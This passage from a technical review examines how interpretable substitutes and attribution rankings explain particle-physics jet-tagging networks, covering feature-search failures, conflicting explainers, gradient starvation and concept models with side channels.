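Two later studies show more clearly how accuracy differs from agreement. Collado, Bauer and colleagues used the energy deposited around each muon to separate muons produced by heavy bosons from muons produced inside jets. In *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets*, Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson (2022) studied hypothetical jets in which some of the particles may be invisible dark matter. Both studies used a particle flow network as the low-level network. The values in the last column below are calculated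 from the published figures using the formula for shared mistakes.

| Task and classifier | AUC | AUC of low-level network | Agreement | Low-level network's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W bosons, seven features | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.971 | 69% |
| Muons, 16 features | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 65% |
| Muons, image network | 0.841 | 0.857 | 0.950 | 88% |
| Dark-matter jets, nothing invisible, 15 features | 0.808 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 59% |
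| Dark-matter jets, 30% invisible, 15 features | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.805 | 60% |

The muon results are the clearest example of equal accuracy without the same decisions. The 16 features match the particle flow network's AUC exactly, while the image network's AUC is lower. But the image network agrees with the particle flow network on 95% of pairs, while the features agree with it on only 90%. Someone choosing a substitute by AUC would therefore pick the features, even though they agree with the particle flow network less often.

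From these figures, the missing ceiling for muons is probably 0.95 or higher, because two trainings of the particle flow network would presumably agree with each other at least as well as the network agrees with one of a different kind. If so, retraining noise explains at most half of the features' 10% disagreement.

For the dark-matter jets in the table, Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson read the equal AUCs as strong evidence that the 15 features capture the relevant information. They also note that the low agreement suggests that the classifiers use distinct strategies, and that a classifier with both kinds of input might do better. These readings are in tension, because if the features had captured everything and both classifiers had used their inputs fully, both would order jets by the likelihood ratio and agree. Either at least one classifier is missing something, or many of the disputed pairs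 are near-ties, which are common in a task this difficult.

Bradshaw, Chang and Ostdiek (2022), in *Creating Simple, Interpretable Anomaly Detectors for New Physics in Jet Substructure*, adapted the search to a network trained without signal examples. Their autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct images of ordinary jets, and a large reconstruction error marks a jet as unusual. They trained small networks to reproduce the autoencoder's scores or its ordering of jets, rather than the true labels. Agreement with the autoencoder on how to order pairs of ordinary jets rose from 72% with mass and momentum to 83% with up to 14 added polynomials, almost as high as with all 102 in the pool.

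At 83% agreement, the small networks matched or beat the autoencoder's AUC for seven of eight kinds of new particle. But for most of these particles they did worse at strict settings, where a tagger accepts very little background. AUC and ADO both average over all pairs, so neither is very sensitive to the few background jets that matter at such settings. In Das and colleagues' top-quark results, nine selected features together with three starting ones reached an AUC of 0.982, close to LorentzNet's 0.987. But when keeping 30% of the signal, they rejected only about 1,250 background jets for each one accepted, compared with about 2,200 for LorentzNet.

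### Where the search fails

The search tests candidates one at a time, so it can miss two features that are useful only together. It can also choose a feature that adds nothing. The first two polynomials that Bradshaw and colleagues' search selected were proportional to $m^2/p_T^2$ and its square. The small networks already had mass and momentum as inputs, and adding the polynomials did not improve agreement.

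Repeating a search can give a different list of features. When Das and colleagues ran theirs five times, the first six features were the same each time, but the lists then began to diverge. By the ninth feature, all five runs differed, with similar performance. Only the first six are stable enough to interpret, and even these are stable only for that feature pool and search method.

Sometimes the pool of candidate features contains no short list that matches the network. Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson found accuracy gaps in four of their six dark-matter scenarios, and the guided search closed only the smallest. In the scenario with the largest gap, adding one polynomial raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.747, compared with 0.776 for the low-level network, and raised agreement with that network only from 0.818 to 0.821. Training a separate classifier for every candidate did no better, which suggests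 that the pool lacked the right features, rather than that the guided search missed them.

Much of the missing information came from soft particles. Removing more of these from the jets eliminated most of the gaps, but in one scenario a gap of 0.021 remained. Running the search for 200 steps then added 200 polynomials but reduced this gap only to 0.010. The jets contained about 60 particles on average, so the features outnumbered the particles they were meant to summarise.

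## Can the ranking of features be trusted?

Suppose a network has already worked out an expert feature for itself, so that one number h in its learned representation always equals the expert feature e. An output that depends on this quantity can use either copy, or both:

$$f = w_1 h + w_2 e, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same output for every jet, so the resulting networks are equally accurate and make the same mistakes. Their relevance scores can still be completely different. For a jet with h = e = 0.6, the basic rule of relevance propagation gives:

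| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Relevance of learned copy | Relevance of expert feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.8 | −1.2 |

The random starting weights determine the split. If h stays equal to e throughout training, plain gradient descent (the simplest training method) changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so their difference stays constant. For example, weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the starting values swaps the final weights, which reverses the ranking.

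This freedom helps explain why Agarwal and colleagues' toy networks could rank z and the particles' momentum shares differently even though they were equally accurate, and why low-ranked features changed between trainings.

The problem affects other ranking methods too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear (strongly correlated with each other), no ranking can have all three of these properties:

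- faithful, meaning that it follows the scores of the model it describes
- stable, meaning that retraining does not change it
- complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order

When features are collinear, two equally good models can score the same pair in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful and complete must then differ between the models, so it can't be stable. A ranking that is both faithful and stable has to leave the pair tied. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

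### Three rankings of the same top-quark taggers

Khot, Neubauer and Roy (2022), in *A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers*, tested how much a ranking depends on the method. They used two million simulated jets, half from top quarks, and ranked the inputs of dense networks in three ways:

- ΔAUC replaces a feature with its average, or with zero, and measures how far the AUC falls.
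- SHAP measures how much a feature changes the prediction when it joins different subsets of the other features, then averages the results.
- LRP divides the output among the inputs, here with a rule that favours positive weights.

One network received the momentum and two angles of each jet's 30 most energetic particles. ΔAUC and SHAP both ranked angles of the leading particles near the top, but LRP assigned the most relevance to transverse momenta, including some that barely differed between top-quark jets and background.

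A second network received 22 features: 20 versions of N-subjettiness, the jet mass and the jet's transverse momentum. For background jets, LRP assigned very high relevance to transverse momentum, although its distribution was similar in both classes. Khot and colleagues then retrained the networks without some of their inputs.

| Inputs | AUC | Background rejection, keeping 30% of signal |
|---|---|---|
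| Particle list | 0.971 | 278 |
| Particle list without the leading particle's transverse momentum | 0.970 | 267 |
| 22 features | 0.980 | 796 |
| 22 features without the jet's transverse momentum | 0.980 | 775 |
| 9 features, with one version of each $\tau_N$ | 0.976 | 516 |

Removing the jet's transverse momentum made almost no difference, so its high LRP score was misleading. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) points out that in layers of rectified linear units, the basic LRP rule amounts to multiplying each input's value by the slope of the output. A feature with a large and nearly constant value can therefore score highly for every jet without helping to tell jets apart. Khot and colleagues used only jets between 550 and 650 GeV and divided the momentum by 1,000, so the network always received a number between 0.55 and 0.65. If the slope were 2, the relevance would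 always lie between 1.1 and 1.3, and most of it would be the same for every jet.

Their remedy is to measure each feature against its average instead of against zero:

$$\delta r_k = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})$$

Here $x_{\setminus k}$ is the same jet with feature k set to its average. In the example, a jet at 0.65 would now score 2 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 0.1. They call the average of the absolute values over jets mean absolute differential (MAD) relevance. They present it as a modification of LRP, but it uses no backward propagation and is a removal test applied to the output. Its rankings agreed better with those from ΔAUC and SHAP.

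The same problem could affect the rankings of Agarwal and colleagues. They scale features from 0 to 1, so a feature whose distribution reaches three standard deviations either side of its mean has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the slope were similar for all jets, the constant part of the feature's relevance would be about three times as large as the typical variation.

### What correlated features did to the rankings

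Some of the 22 features were almost perfectly correlated, such as $\tau_1^{(1)}$ and $\tau_1^{(2)}$, which differ only in the power β. ΔAUC ranked $\tau_1^{(2)}$ and $\tau_2^{(2)}$ above jet mass, even though mass differs strongly between the two kinds of jet and is only weakly correlated with the other leading features.

Replacing one of two nearly identical features with its average can exaggerate or understate its importance. Suppose a network calculates 10a − 9b, where a and b are nearly equal. For a jet with a = b = 0.8, the output is 0.8. Setting b to an average of 0.5 raises the output to 3.5, even though a retrained network could use a alone. If the network calculates 0.5a + 0.5b instead, setting b to its average lowers the output only from 0.8 to 0.65, and each feature looks less important than the two are together.

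Khot and colleagues wanted to separate each feature's own contribution from the effect of its correlations, so they kept one version of each $\tau_N$ and retrained the network. The most important features were then $\tau_1^{(1)}$, $\tau_2^{(1)}$ and jet mass by both ΔAUC and SHAP. The correlations among these three are at most about 0.4, which makes the new ranking easier to interpret.

Khot and colleagues call the smaller network's performance almost identical to the larger one's, and the AUC falls only from 0.980 to 0.976. At the stricter setting in the table, however, the smaller network lets through about 54% more background. Highly correlated features can still contain useful information in their small differences. In Datta and Larkoski's two-particle example, the ratio of $\tau_1^{(2)}$ to $\tau_1^{(1)}$ gives the angle between the particles, which neither feature gives alone.

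### Three explainers that disagree

More recent methods have not settled whether the ranking of features can be trusted. Patel and Ganguly (2026), in *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, applied three attribution methods to three taggers: LundNet, ParticleNet and Particle Transformer. They represented each jet as a graph by undoing its clustering step by step. Each emission became a node with five properties, including its angle and its transverse momentum relative to the emitter, $k_T$.

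GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the graph that preserves the network's prediction. GNNShap removes connections in many combinations and averages each connection's contribution. GradCAM multiplies the network's internal activations by the average slope of the output with respect to them. None of the three uses relevance propagation, and they score emissions rather than expert features, so the comparison concerns attribution in general.

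Patel and Ganguly tested the explanations with two fidelity scores. They selected the part of the graph whose connections had an importance above 0.5, then measured how much the probability of the correct class fell when they removed that part and when they kept only that part. A good explanation should give a fall near 1 in the first test and near 0 in the second.

For Higgs and top-quark jets, GNNShap's explanations of Particle Transformer behaved this way. For ordinary quark and gluon jets, removing the selected part made almost no difference. Patel and Ganguly reason that the network recognises these jets by the absence of a hard splitting, so a jet still looks ordinary after some of its soft emissions are deleted. This is plausible, but an explainer that picked the wrong connections would produce the same result. Patel and Ganguly suggest removing random connections for comparison, but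 leave this to future work. Without that comparison, even the large falls for Higgs and top-quark jets are hard to judge, because deleting any sizeable part of a graph might confuse the network.

GNNExplainer and GradCAM also produced large falls for Higgs and top-quark jets, but they gave considerable weight to soft emissions as well as hard splittings. GNNShap concentrated on the hard splittings, which come from the decay of the heavy particle. High fidelity therefore did not identify one correct explanation. Patel and Ganguly also describe a comparison with the splittings that the simulation traces to the decay. This could have helped to decide between the explainers, but they report no scores for it.

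To measure agreement, they used each explainer's importance scores to calculate a weighted average of every emission property in a jet, then correlated these averages between explainers. For the logarithm of $k_T$ in Higgs jets, the correlations were:

| Tagger | GNNExplainer and GNNShap | GradCAM and GNNExplainer | GradCAM and GNNShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LundNet | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| ParticleNet | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
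| Particle Transformer | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The pair of explainers that agrees best changes with the tagger, and on LundNet no pair agrees to any useful extent. Even these figures may overstate the agreement, because both sets of importance scores are used to average the same emissions, and random scores would usually give correlated averages too. For ParticleNet and Higgs jets, the strongest agreement (0.91, between GradCAM and GNNShap) was on ψ, the angle of an emission around its emitter. That angle should be useless for tagging, because radiation has no preferred direction around the emitter.

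Patel and Ganguly conclude that the best explainer depends on the tagger, and recommend using several. They favour GNNShap for Particle Transformer and LundNet, and GradCAM for ParticleNet, largely because those combinations correlate best with known jet features. But this choice assumes that the networks use known features, when the explanations were supposed to show whether they do.

Their strongest claim also conflicts with their own table. They write that GNNShap's averages for Particle Transformer correlate at +0.65 and +0.63 with $\tau_2/\tau_1$ in Higgs jets, and infer that the network has learned something close to that ratio. The table gives −0.36 for both. The larger values match entries in a different table, which lists the agreement between GNNShap and GNNExplainer.

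### Do the scores depend on what the network learned?

An explanation of a trained network should change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. Sixt and colleagues describe how Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods this way in 2018, randomising a network's layers, starting with the last, and checking whether the heatmaps changed. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed the same when only the last layer was random, even though that layer produces the final prediction.

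Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in many other methods that send modified scores backwards through a network, including LRP with the alpha-beta rule. With α = 1 and β = 0, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix that has no negative entries. Multiplying several such matrices tends to wash out differences in the starting values. For example, suppose every layer uses

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^3 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.58 & 0.56 \\ 0.42 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

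After three layers, the relevance ends up divided 58 to 42 if it all starts on the first neuron, and 56 to 44 if it all starts on the second. The final map hardly depends on where the relevance started, so it contains little information about the later layers. In a network with four convolutional and two dense layers, Sixt and colleagues started from different random relevances and obtained maps with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means that two maps are proportional.

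The basic rule avoids this problem because negative entries prevent the matrices from converging this way. This matters because Agarwal and colleagues used the closely related epsilon rule for dense layers and the alpha-beta rule only for convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues tested nearly the same combination on VGG-16, a standard image network. Randomising the weights changed the heatmaps, but mainly by making whole regions stronger or weaker. The dense layers could not shift relevance to different details within a region.

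The criticism therefore hardly applies to the scores of the expert features, which depend only on dense layers. The total relevance assigned to the learned representation also depends on those layers, although some of it can cancel on the way to the pixels. In the particle-list network, each of the 17 quantities has its own convolutional layers, so the criticism hardly affects the division of relevance among quantities, but it does affect the division among particles. It most weakens the evidence from the image heatmaps, from which Agarwal and colleagues inferred that the toy network had learned the position and intensity of the subjets. It largely does not apply to the recurrent network, for which the epsilon rule was used throughout.

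Defenders of these methods say critics have misunderstood what the maps represent. According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), the maps show the input information that a decision uses, rather than a score for each input. Sixt and colleagues themselves accept that insensitivity to later layers may be harmless in some applications, such as finding local signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. This defence may justify the heatmaps, but it gives little support for a ranking, because a ranking has to treat the numbers as scores.

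### Can a score predict what happens when a feature changes?

A physicist might expect that raising a feature with a large positive score would raise the network's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods cannot support this inference. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness means that the scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline, which is a reference example or set of examples:

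$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Linearity means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties.

Suppose a network has one input, x, and its output is 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 2 at the example, x = 1. Between those points the output could rise steadily, climb to 3 and fall back to 2, or reach 2 early and stay flat. Any complete method must give the input a score of 2 in all three cases, even though a small increase in x from 1 would raise the output in the first, lower it in the second and leave it unchanged in the third.

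Bilodeau and colleagues show that for sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, using such scores to tell these cases apart can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing. The guarantee would have to hold for every model in the class, including models that training would never produce, and a defender could object to that. But the theorem does allow for extra assumptions about the training method or the data, and they also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, where plain slopes were often more reliable.

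The theorem applies to the SHAP rankings of Khot and colleagues. It does not directly cover the rules used by Agarwal and colleagues, because biases and the epsilon term prevent their scores from being complete. When ε is very small, an expert feature's score is close to its value times the slope, so dividing the score by the value would recover the local effect of changing the feature. Readers cannot do this with the published bars, which average normalised absolute scores over many jets.

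*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends attribution more generally, arguing that it fails when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Relevance propagation divides one trained network's output among its inputs, measuring each against zero. It does not show whether another network would need the same features, which only further experiments can determine.

### Checks that make a ranking worth more

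The most direct check is to remove a feature, either by shuffling its values or by retraining without it. Shuffling the values among jets, without retraining, tests whether this particular network relies on the feature. Retraining without it tests whether the other inputs can replace it. In the duplicate example with all the weight on e, shuffling e would ruin the output, while retraining without e would not hurt performance. Both results would be correct, because this network relies on e but a retrained one would not need it.

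Shuffling can also create impossible jets, for instance by combining a large mass with N-subjettiness values that rule it out. The network was not trained on such jets, so its output may change for that reason alone. Retraining avoids this problem but takes more computation. Sixt and colleagues cite a study in which Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked inputs and then retrained an image classifier. In that test, two popular attribution methods did worse than choosing inputs at random. A similar test of Agarwal and colleagues' ranking would compare their five most relevant features with many random sets of five.

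Correlated features should be shuffled, removed and scored as a group. The best way to score a group is to add the signed relevances and then take the absolute value. In the table at the start of this section, the signed scores add up to 0.6 in every row, however the network divides its weights. The absolute scores add up to 0.6 in the first three rows but 3.0 in the last. Grouping works less well when the learned representation duplicates an expert feature, because its numbers have no labels to show which ones match that feature.

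Repeated training shows which differences in the ranking are stable. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least five models to test whether two features have a reliable order, and an average over at least 25 to get a stable ranking, with ties where the order remains unclear. They also estimate how many models a given pair needs:

$$M_{\min} = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the true difference between the two average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one training to another. If the differences follow a bell curve, this number of trainings leaves a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. The four trainings that Agarwal and colleagues used are enough when Δ is at least 0.82σ. A pair of features with half that difference would need about 16. After averaging, the ranking describes a collection of networks, and any one of them may divide its relevance differently.

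A random feature shows how much relevance an input can receive by chance. A shuffled copy of a real feature, added before training, is a good choice because it has the same average and spread as the original but no connection to the class. If jet momentum and its shuffled copy both received high relevance, the constant part of the score would probably be the cause.

Patel and Ganguly's angle ψ works as a control of this kind. They report that its correlations with standard jet features stayed below about 0.13 in nearly all cases, but their tables include values of 0.40 and 0.45 for top-quark jets above 800 GeV in Particle Transformer. Correlations of similar size for other properties of those jets are therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about those properties.

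The toy jets had two such controls, the subjet radii. The image usually ranked below both, even though the image alone was enough to classify the jets almost perfectly. A feature that ranks below a random control may therefore be unimportant to that network but still contain nearly all the information the task requires.

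## When a network has expert features and its own, which does it learn to use?

An augmented network starts training with its expert features already calculated. Its learned representation is much less useful at first, because the layers that produce it still have random weights. If the network can soon classify most jets correctly from the expert features, those layers have little left to learn from. The augmented network may then rely heavily on an expert feature such as jet mass, even if the low-level network never computed it.

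### How one feature can crowd out another

Classifiers usually train by reducing the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Take a network with one expert feature e and one learned feature h:

$$s = a\,e + b\,h, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here s is the logit and p is the probability that the jet is signal. For a signal jet the cross-entropy is −log p, and the training signal that reaches h is

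$$-\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial h} = (1-p)\,b$$

The factor 1 − p is the prediction error. It is about 0.5 at the start, when the network is guessing, and falls to 0.02 once the expert feature alone has raised p to 0.98. For the same b, all the layers behind h then learn from this jet 25 times more slowly.

The effect is stronger when h takes more work to learn. In an invented example, e is 1 for every signal jet and −1 for every background jet, and so is a raw input x. The network multiplies e by one weight, but multiplies x by one, two or three weights in a row. All weights start at 0.1 and training proceeds in very small steps. When p reaches 0.98 for signal jets, the logit is 3.89, and the two inputs contribute:

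| Weights between x and the output | Contribution of e | Contribution of x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 2.55 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 3.89 | 0.004 |

With three weights, the network hardly uses x. Training would have to run more than 150 times as long for x to supply a tenth of the logit. But if we remove e and train the same network again, x supplies the whole logit of 3.89.

The calculation depends only on how well x predicts the class. The augmented network would therefore rely on the expert feature e to the same extent whether x was a copy of e or an equally predictive but quite different feature, such as the brightness of part of an image.

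The contrast is usually less extreme in real networks, because they have many paths from input to output and some of their internal values are useful before any training. Expert features also leave some jets misclassified. Suppose they give 950 of 1,000 jets a probability of 0.98 for the correct class, and the other 50 a probability of 0.1. The errors total 950 × 0.02 = 19 for the first group and 50 × 0.9 = 45 for the second, so about 70% of the remaining training signal comes from 5% of the jets. The learned representation may therefore specialise in whatever the expert features miss, whereas a low-level network has to learn to classify all the jets.

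This could also explain why nearly all the relevance went to z and θ in Agarwal and colleagues' toy example. With those features available, the image layers had few errors left to learn from, regardless of what the original image network had learned. On simulated jets, the expert features left more errors to correct, and the image kept a substantial share of the relevance.

### Experiments with competing features

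*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strength. They analysed a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights, with two features that occur together in some examples. If $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

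$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d\sigma_1^2} < 0$$

Strengthening one feature reduces how much the trained network uses the other. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that this result concerns the end of training and does not directly show the gradients shrinking during training. It also describes a similar effect in images of textures, where networks learned from a few broad patterns although the fine detail was more predictive.

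Pezeshki and colleagues also trained networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. With ordinary training, the network was 91.1% accurate on the training images and 23.7% accurate on the test images. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0% on the test, so the shapes were learnable. Some labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of all labels. Colour was both easier to learn and more reliable during training, and the experiment does not show which advantage mattered more.

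Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, separated how easy a feature is to extract from how reliably it predicts the label. Their inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard one that required a non-linear calculation. They kept the hard feature matching the label in 90% of examples and varied how often the easy one did. To measure reliance, they tested the network on data in which only one feature was still informative. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature matched the label in only 80% of examples. An expert feature could likewise displace a more accurate quantity that the low-level network would have learned.

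They then tried images of coloured, textured shapes in which two properties predicted the label equally well. When the two were colour and shape, a linear classifier could read colour from the trained network's activations almost perfectly, but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When the two were shape and texture, the network favoured shape. This order (colour, then shape, then texture) matched how easily a linear classifier could read each property from an untrained network. An expert feature enters the junction as a ready-made number, so on this evidence the network should usually favour it.

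*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more extreme case, from an experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other a 1 and a truck. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their predictions. Larger networks and several changes to the training method did not get them to use the photograph. But the 2026 paper reports a way of finding networks that do, so networks can represent such a solution, and whether they reach it depends on how one searches.

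### How much the outcome depends on the training

Hermann and Lampinen used only 256 training examples in the experiment with easy and hard features. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the amount of data affects which features a network uses. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For N examples, a model with a description length of L bits has a total cost of

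$$L + N D$$

where D is the number of extra bits per example that the model needs because its predictions are imperfect. Suppose a rule based on an expert feature takes 50 bits to describe and wastes 0.05 bits per jet, while a rule based on the raw data takes 5,050 bits and wastes 0.01. The expert rule is cheaper up to 5,000 / 0.04 = 125,000 jets, and the raw-data rule is cheaper beyond that.

Supplying an expert feature shortens any rule that uses it, because the rule no longer has to include the feature's calculation. The augmented network may therefore need more data than the low-level network before it uses the raw input in the same way. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on digits with three clues to the label: shape, colour and a pattern of marked pixels. As the training set grew, networks switched from one clue to another in the order the theory predicted. Training an augmented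 network on training sets of different sizes would show whether its reliance on expert features also changes with the amount of data.

*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares several training algorithms and finds that some responses to competing features occur with all of them, while others occur only with some.

How easy a feature is to learn affects how strongly a network represents it, even when features do not compete. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output an easy feature and a hard one separately. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard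 feature first reduced the gap but did not close it.

The pattern has exceptions. Image networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some small networks slightly favoured the hard feature when trained with moderate dropout and Adam, a common optimiser.

### Late junctions in other fields

Like augmented networks, networks that combine video with sound often join their inputs near the output. Each input first passes through its own layers, called an encoder. In *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) tested what these encoders learn. They trained two encoders together, froze them, and then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output separately. For comparison, they did the same with encoders trained alone. The table shows the percentage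 of test examples each classifier got right.

| Dataset and encoder | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, video frames | 23.2 | 15.6 |
| VGG-Sound, audio | 45.2 | 43.4 |
| UCF101, video frames | 77.1 | 75.7 |
| UCF101, motion between frames | 75.0 | 48.1 |

All four encoders learned less when they trained together, but some were affected much more than others. Du and colleagues explain that a joint network learns the easiest features from either input until it makes no errors on the training data, and then stops learning because it has no errors left to correct.

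*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports a more severe failure. It divided data from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, unequally among three artificial inputs. When almost all the data went to one input, a network trained on that input alone reached 74.4% accuracy, but the encoder for the same input in a joint network reached only 2.6%. The paper suggests that the joint network had fitted the training data before any of its encoders learned to recognise the categories.

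Joining the inputs late in the network may make the problem worse. In the linear networks that *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyses, the network uses only one input for longer when the inputs are joined later. These networks never learn to use the second input if it is completely redundant. However, *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) notes that researchers have seen networks ignore some of their inputs with many ways of joining them, so joining them earlier would not necessarily solve the problem.

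Every input in these studies needs its own encoder, whereas expert features need none, so they have a larger head start in training. The imbalance could therefore be greater in an augmented network, but testing this would require evaluating the learned representation on its own, as Du and colleagues did.

### Concept models with a side channel

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as whiskers and a tail, and then uses only those concepts to decide whether a photograph shows a cat. An incomplete list of concepts makes the model less accurate, so many designers add a side channel, a set of unrestricted learned numbers that bypasses the concepts. The concepts then correspond to the expert features, and the side channel to the learned representation.

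Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, review several models of this kind. The hybrid post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues is among the simplest. It calculates one score from the concepts c(x), for example as a weighted sum, and adds a correction r(x) from the side channel:

$$s = \sum_j w_j\,c_j(x) + r(x)$$

The hybrid model adds the concepts' contribution to r(x), so it is easy to see how much each contributed to a decision. An augmented network mixes its inputs in dense layers, which makes the contributions harder to separate. However, the hybrid model's formula does not prevent r(x) from learning the whole task, including what the concepts could have supplied.

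Concepts can also contain information they shouldn't. A network may score the presence of whiskers as 0.83 for one animal and 0.81 for another, and training on the final task can turn these small differences into a code for the species. Mahinpei and colleagues and Havasi and colleagues studied this problem, known as leakage. Debot and Marra guard against it by rounding each concept to yes or no and by keeping the final task from influencing how the network predicts concepts.

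Expert features for jets are immune to this form of leakage because training cannot change the formulas that calculate them. But the learned representation can still duplicate these features. One remedy is to train the side channel to contain nothing already in the concepts. Debot and Marra argue that this is not sufficient for a model to rely on its concepts, because the side channel may still contain other information about the class, and that it is not necessary, because the classifier may ignore a duplicate.

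A network may also need the side channel because its final layers are too simple to compute the answer from the concepts. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the answer, but a weighted sum of them cannot calculate it. The side channel can help by supplying the combinations "first but not second" and "second but not first".

Something similar may have affected Agarwal and colleagues' recurrent toy network, which relied mainly on the particle list. In their diagrams, the expert features enter that network just before its final dense layer, but they enter the convolutional networks before two ReLU layers. This is at best part of the explanation, since a simple threshold on θ correctly classifies nearly all the toy jets.

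### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra measure this reliance by running a model twice. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace the side channel with a value that doesn't depend on the example, such as its average. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of examples for which the decision stays the same:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = P\big(y_{\text{normal}} = y_{\text{concepts only}}\big)$$

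For an augmented jet network, one would replace h′(x) with its average over all jets and measure the share of decisions that stay the same. If the two classes are equally common, a network that ignored its expert features would give every jet the same answer after this replacement, so about half of its decisions would stay the same. The practical minimum is therefore around 50%.

The score also needs a reasonably large sample. Debot and Marra say that a score of 60% on 1,000 examples would have a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

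They compared SIS with a measure from Havasi and colleagues, which estimates how much of the information about the class is in the concepts. That measure is close to sufficiency, while SIS measures reliance. If the concepts contain all the information needed but the classifier uses only a copy of it in the side channel, Havasi and colleagues' measure is at its maximum even though the classifier uses no concept directly.

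Debot and Marra tested several models on photographs of celebrities and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task, where the concepts identify both digits and some models had final layers flexible enough to add them. The models relied on the side channel for work that the concepts could have done.

The invented example with e and x would suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that the network had to learn these concepts from the same images as the side channel, so they had no head start. Debot and Marra also let the final task shape the side channel directly but prevented it from shaping the concepts. Some of the gap may come from the test. For models trained only for accuracy, they replaced the side channel with its average, which the model may never have encountered. For models trained to score well, they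 used a replacement value learned during training.

### Designs that limit the problem

The most direct safeguard is to freeze the low-level network and train only the junction:

$$f_{\text{frozen}}(x) = g'(h(x),\, e(x))$$

The representation h(x) has no prime here because it is the same representation that needs explaining. Both inputs are ready when training starts, as e and x are in the first row of the table. But freezing does not remove duplicate features, so the junction can still divide its weights between them in many ways.

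Training a new junction on top of a frozen network can also favour the learned representation over the expert features. A trained network's last layers usually separate the classes well already, so the junction may need little else. It could then make no use of jet mass, even if the frozen network calculates mass in an earlier layer. Low reliance on an expert feature in this design would therefore not show that the original network doesn't use that information.

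Freezing can also cost accuracy, because the encoders cannot learn patterns that are useful only in combination with the other input. Du and colleagues compared three approaches on selected classes of VGG-Sound. Averaging the predictions of separate networks did worst, a linear classifier on frozen encoders did better, and full joint training did best. They also propose a compromise, in which the whole network trains but pays a penalty when its encoders' outputs move away from those of encoders trained alone. For jets, the total loss would be

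$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert h'(x) - h(x)\rVert^2$$

A large λ keeps the learned representation close to the original, while a small one leaves it freer to adapt to the expert features.

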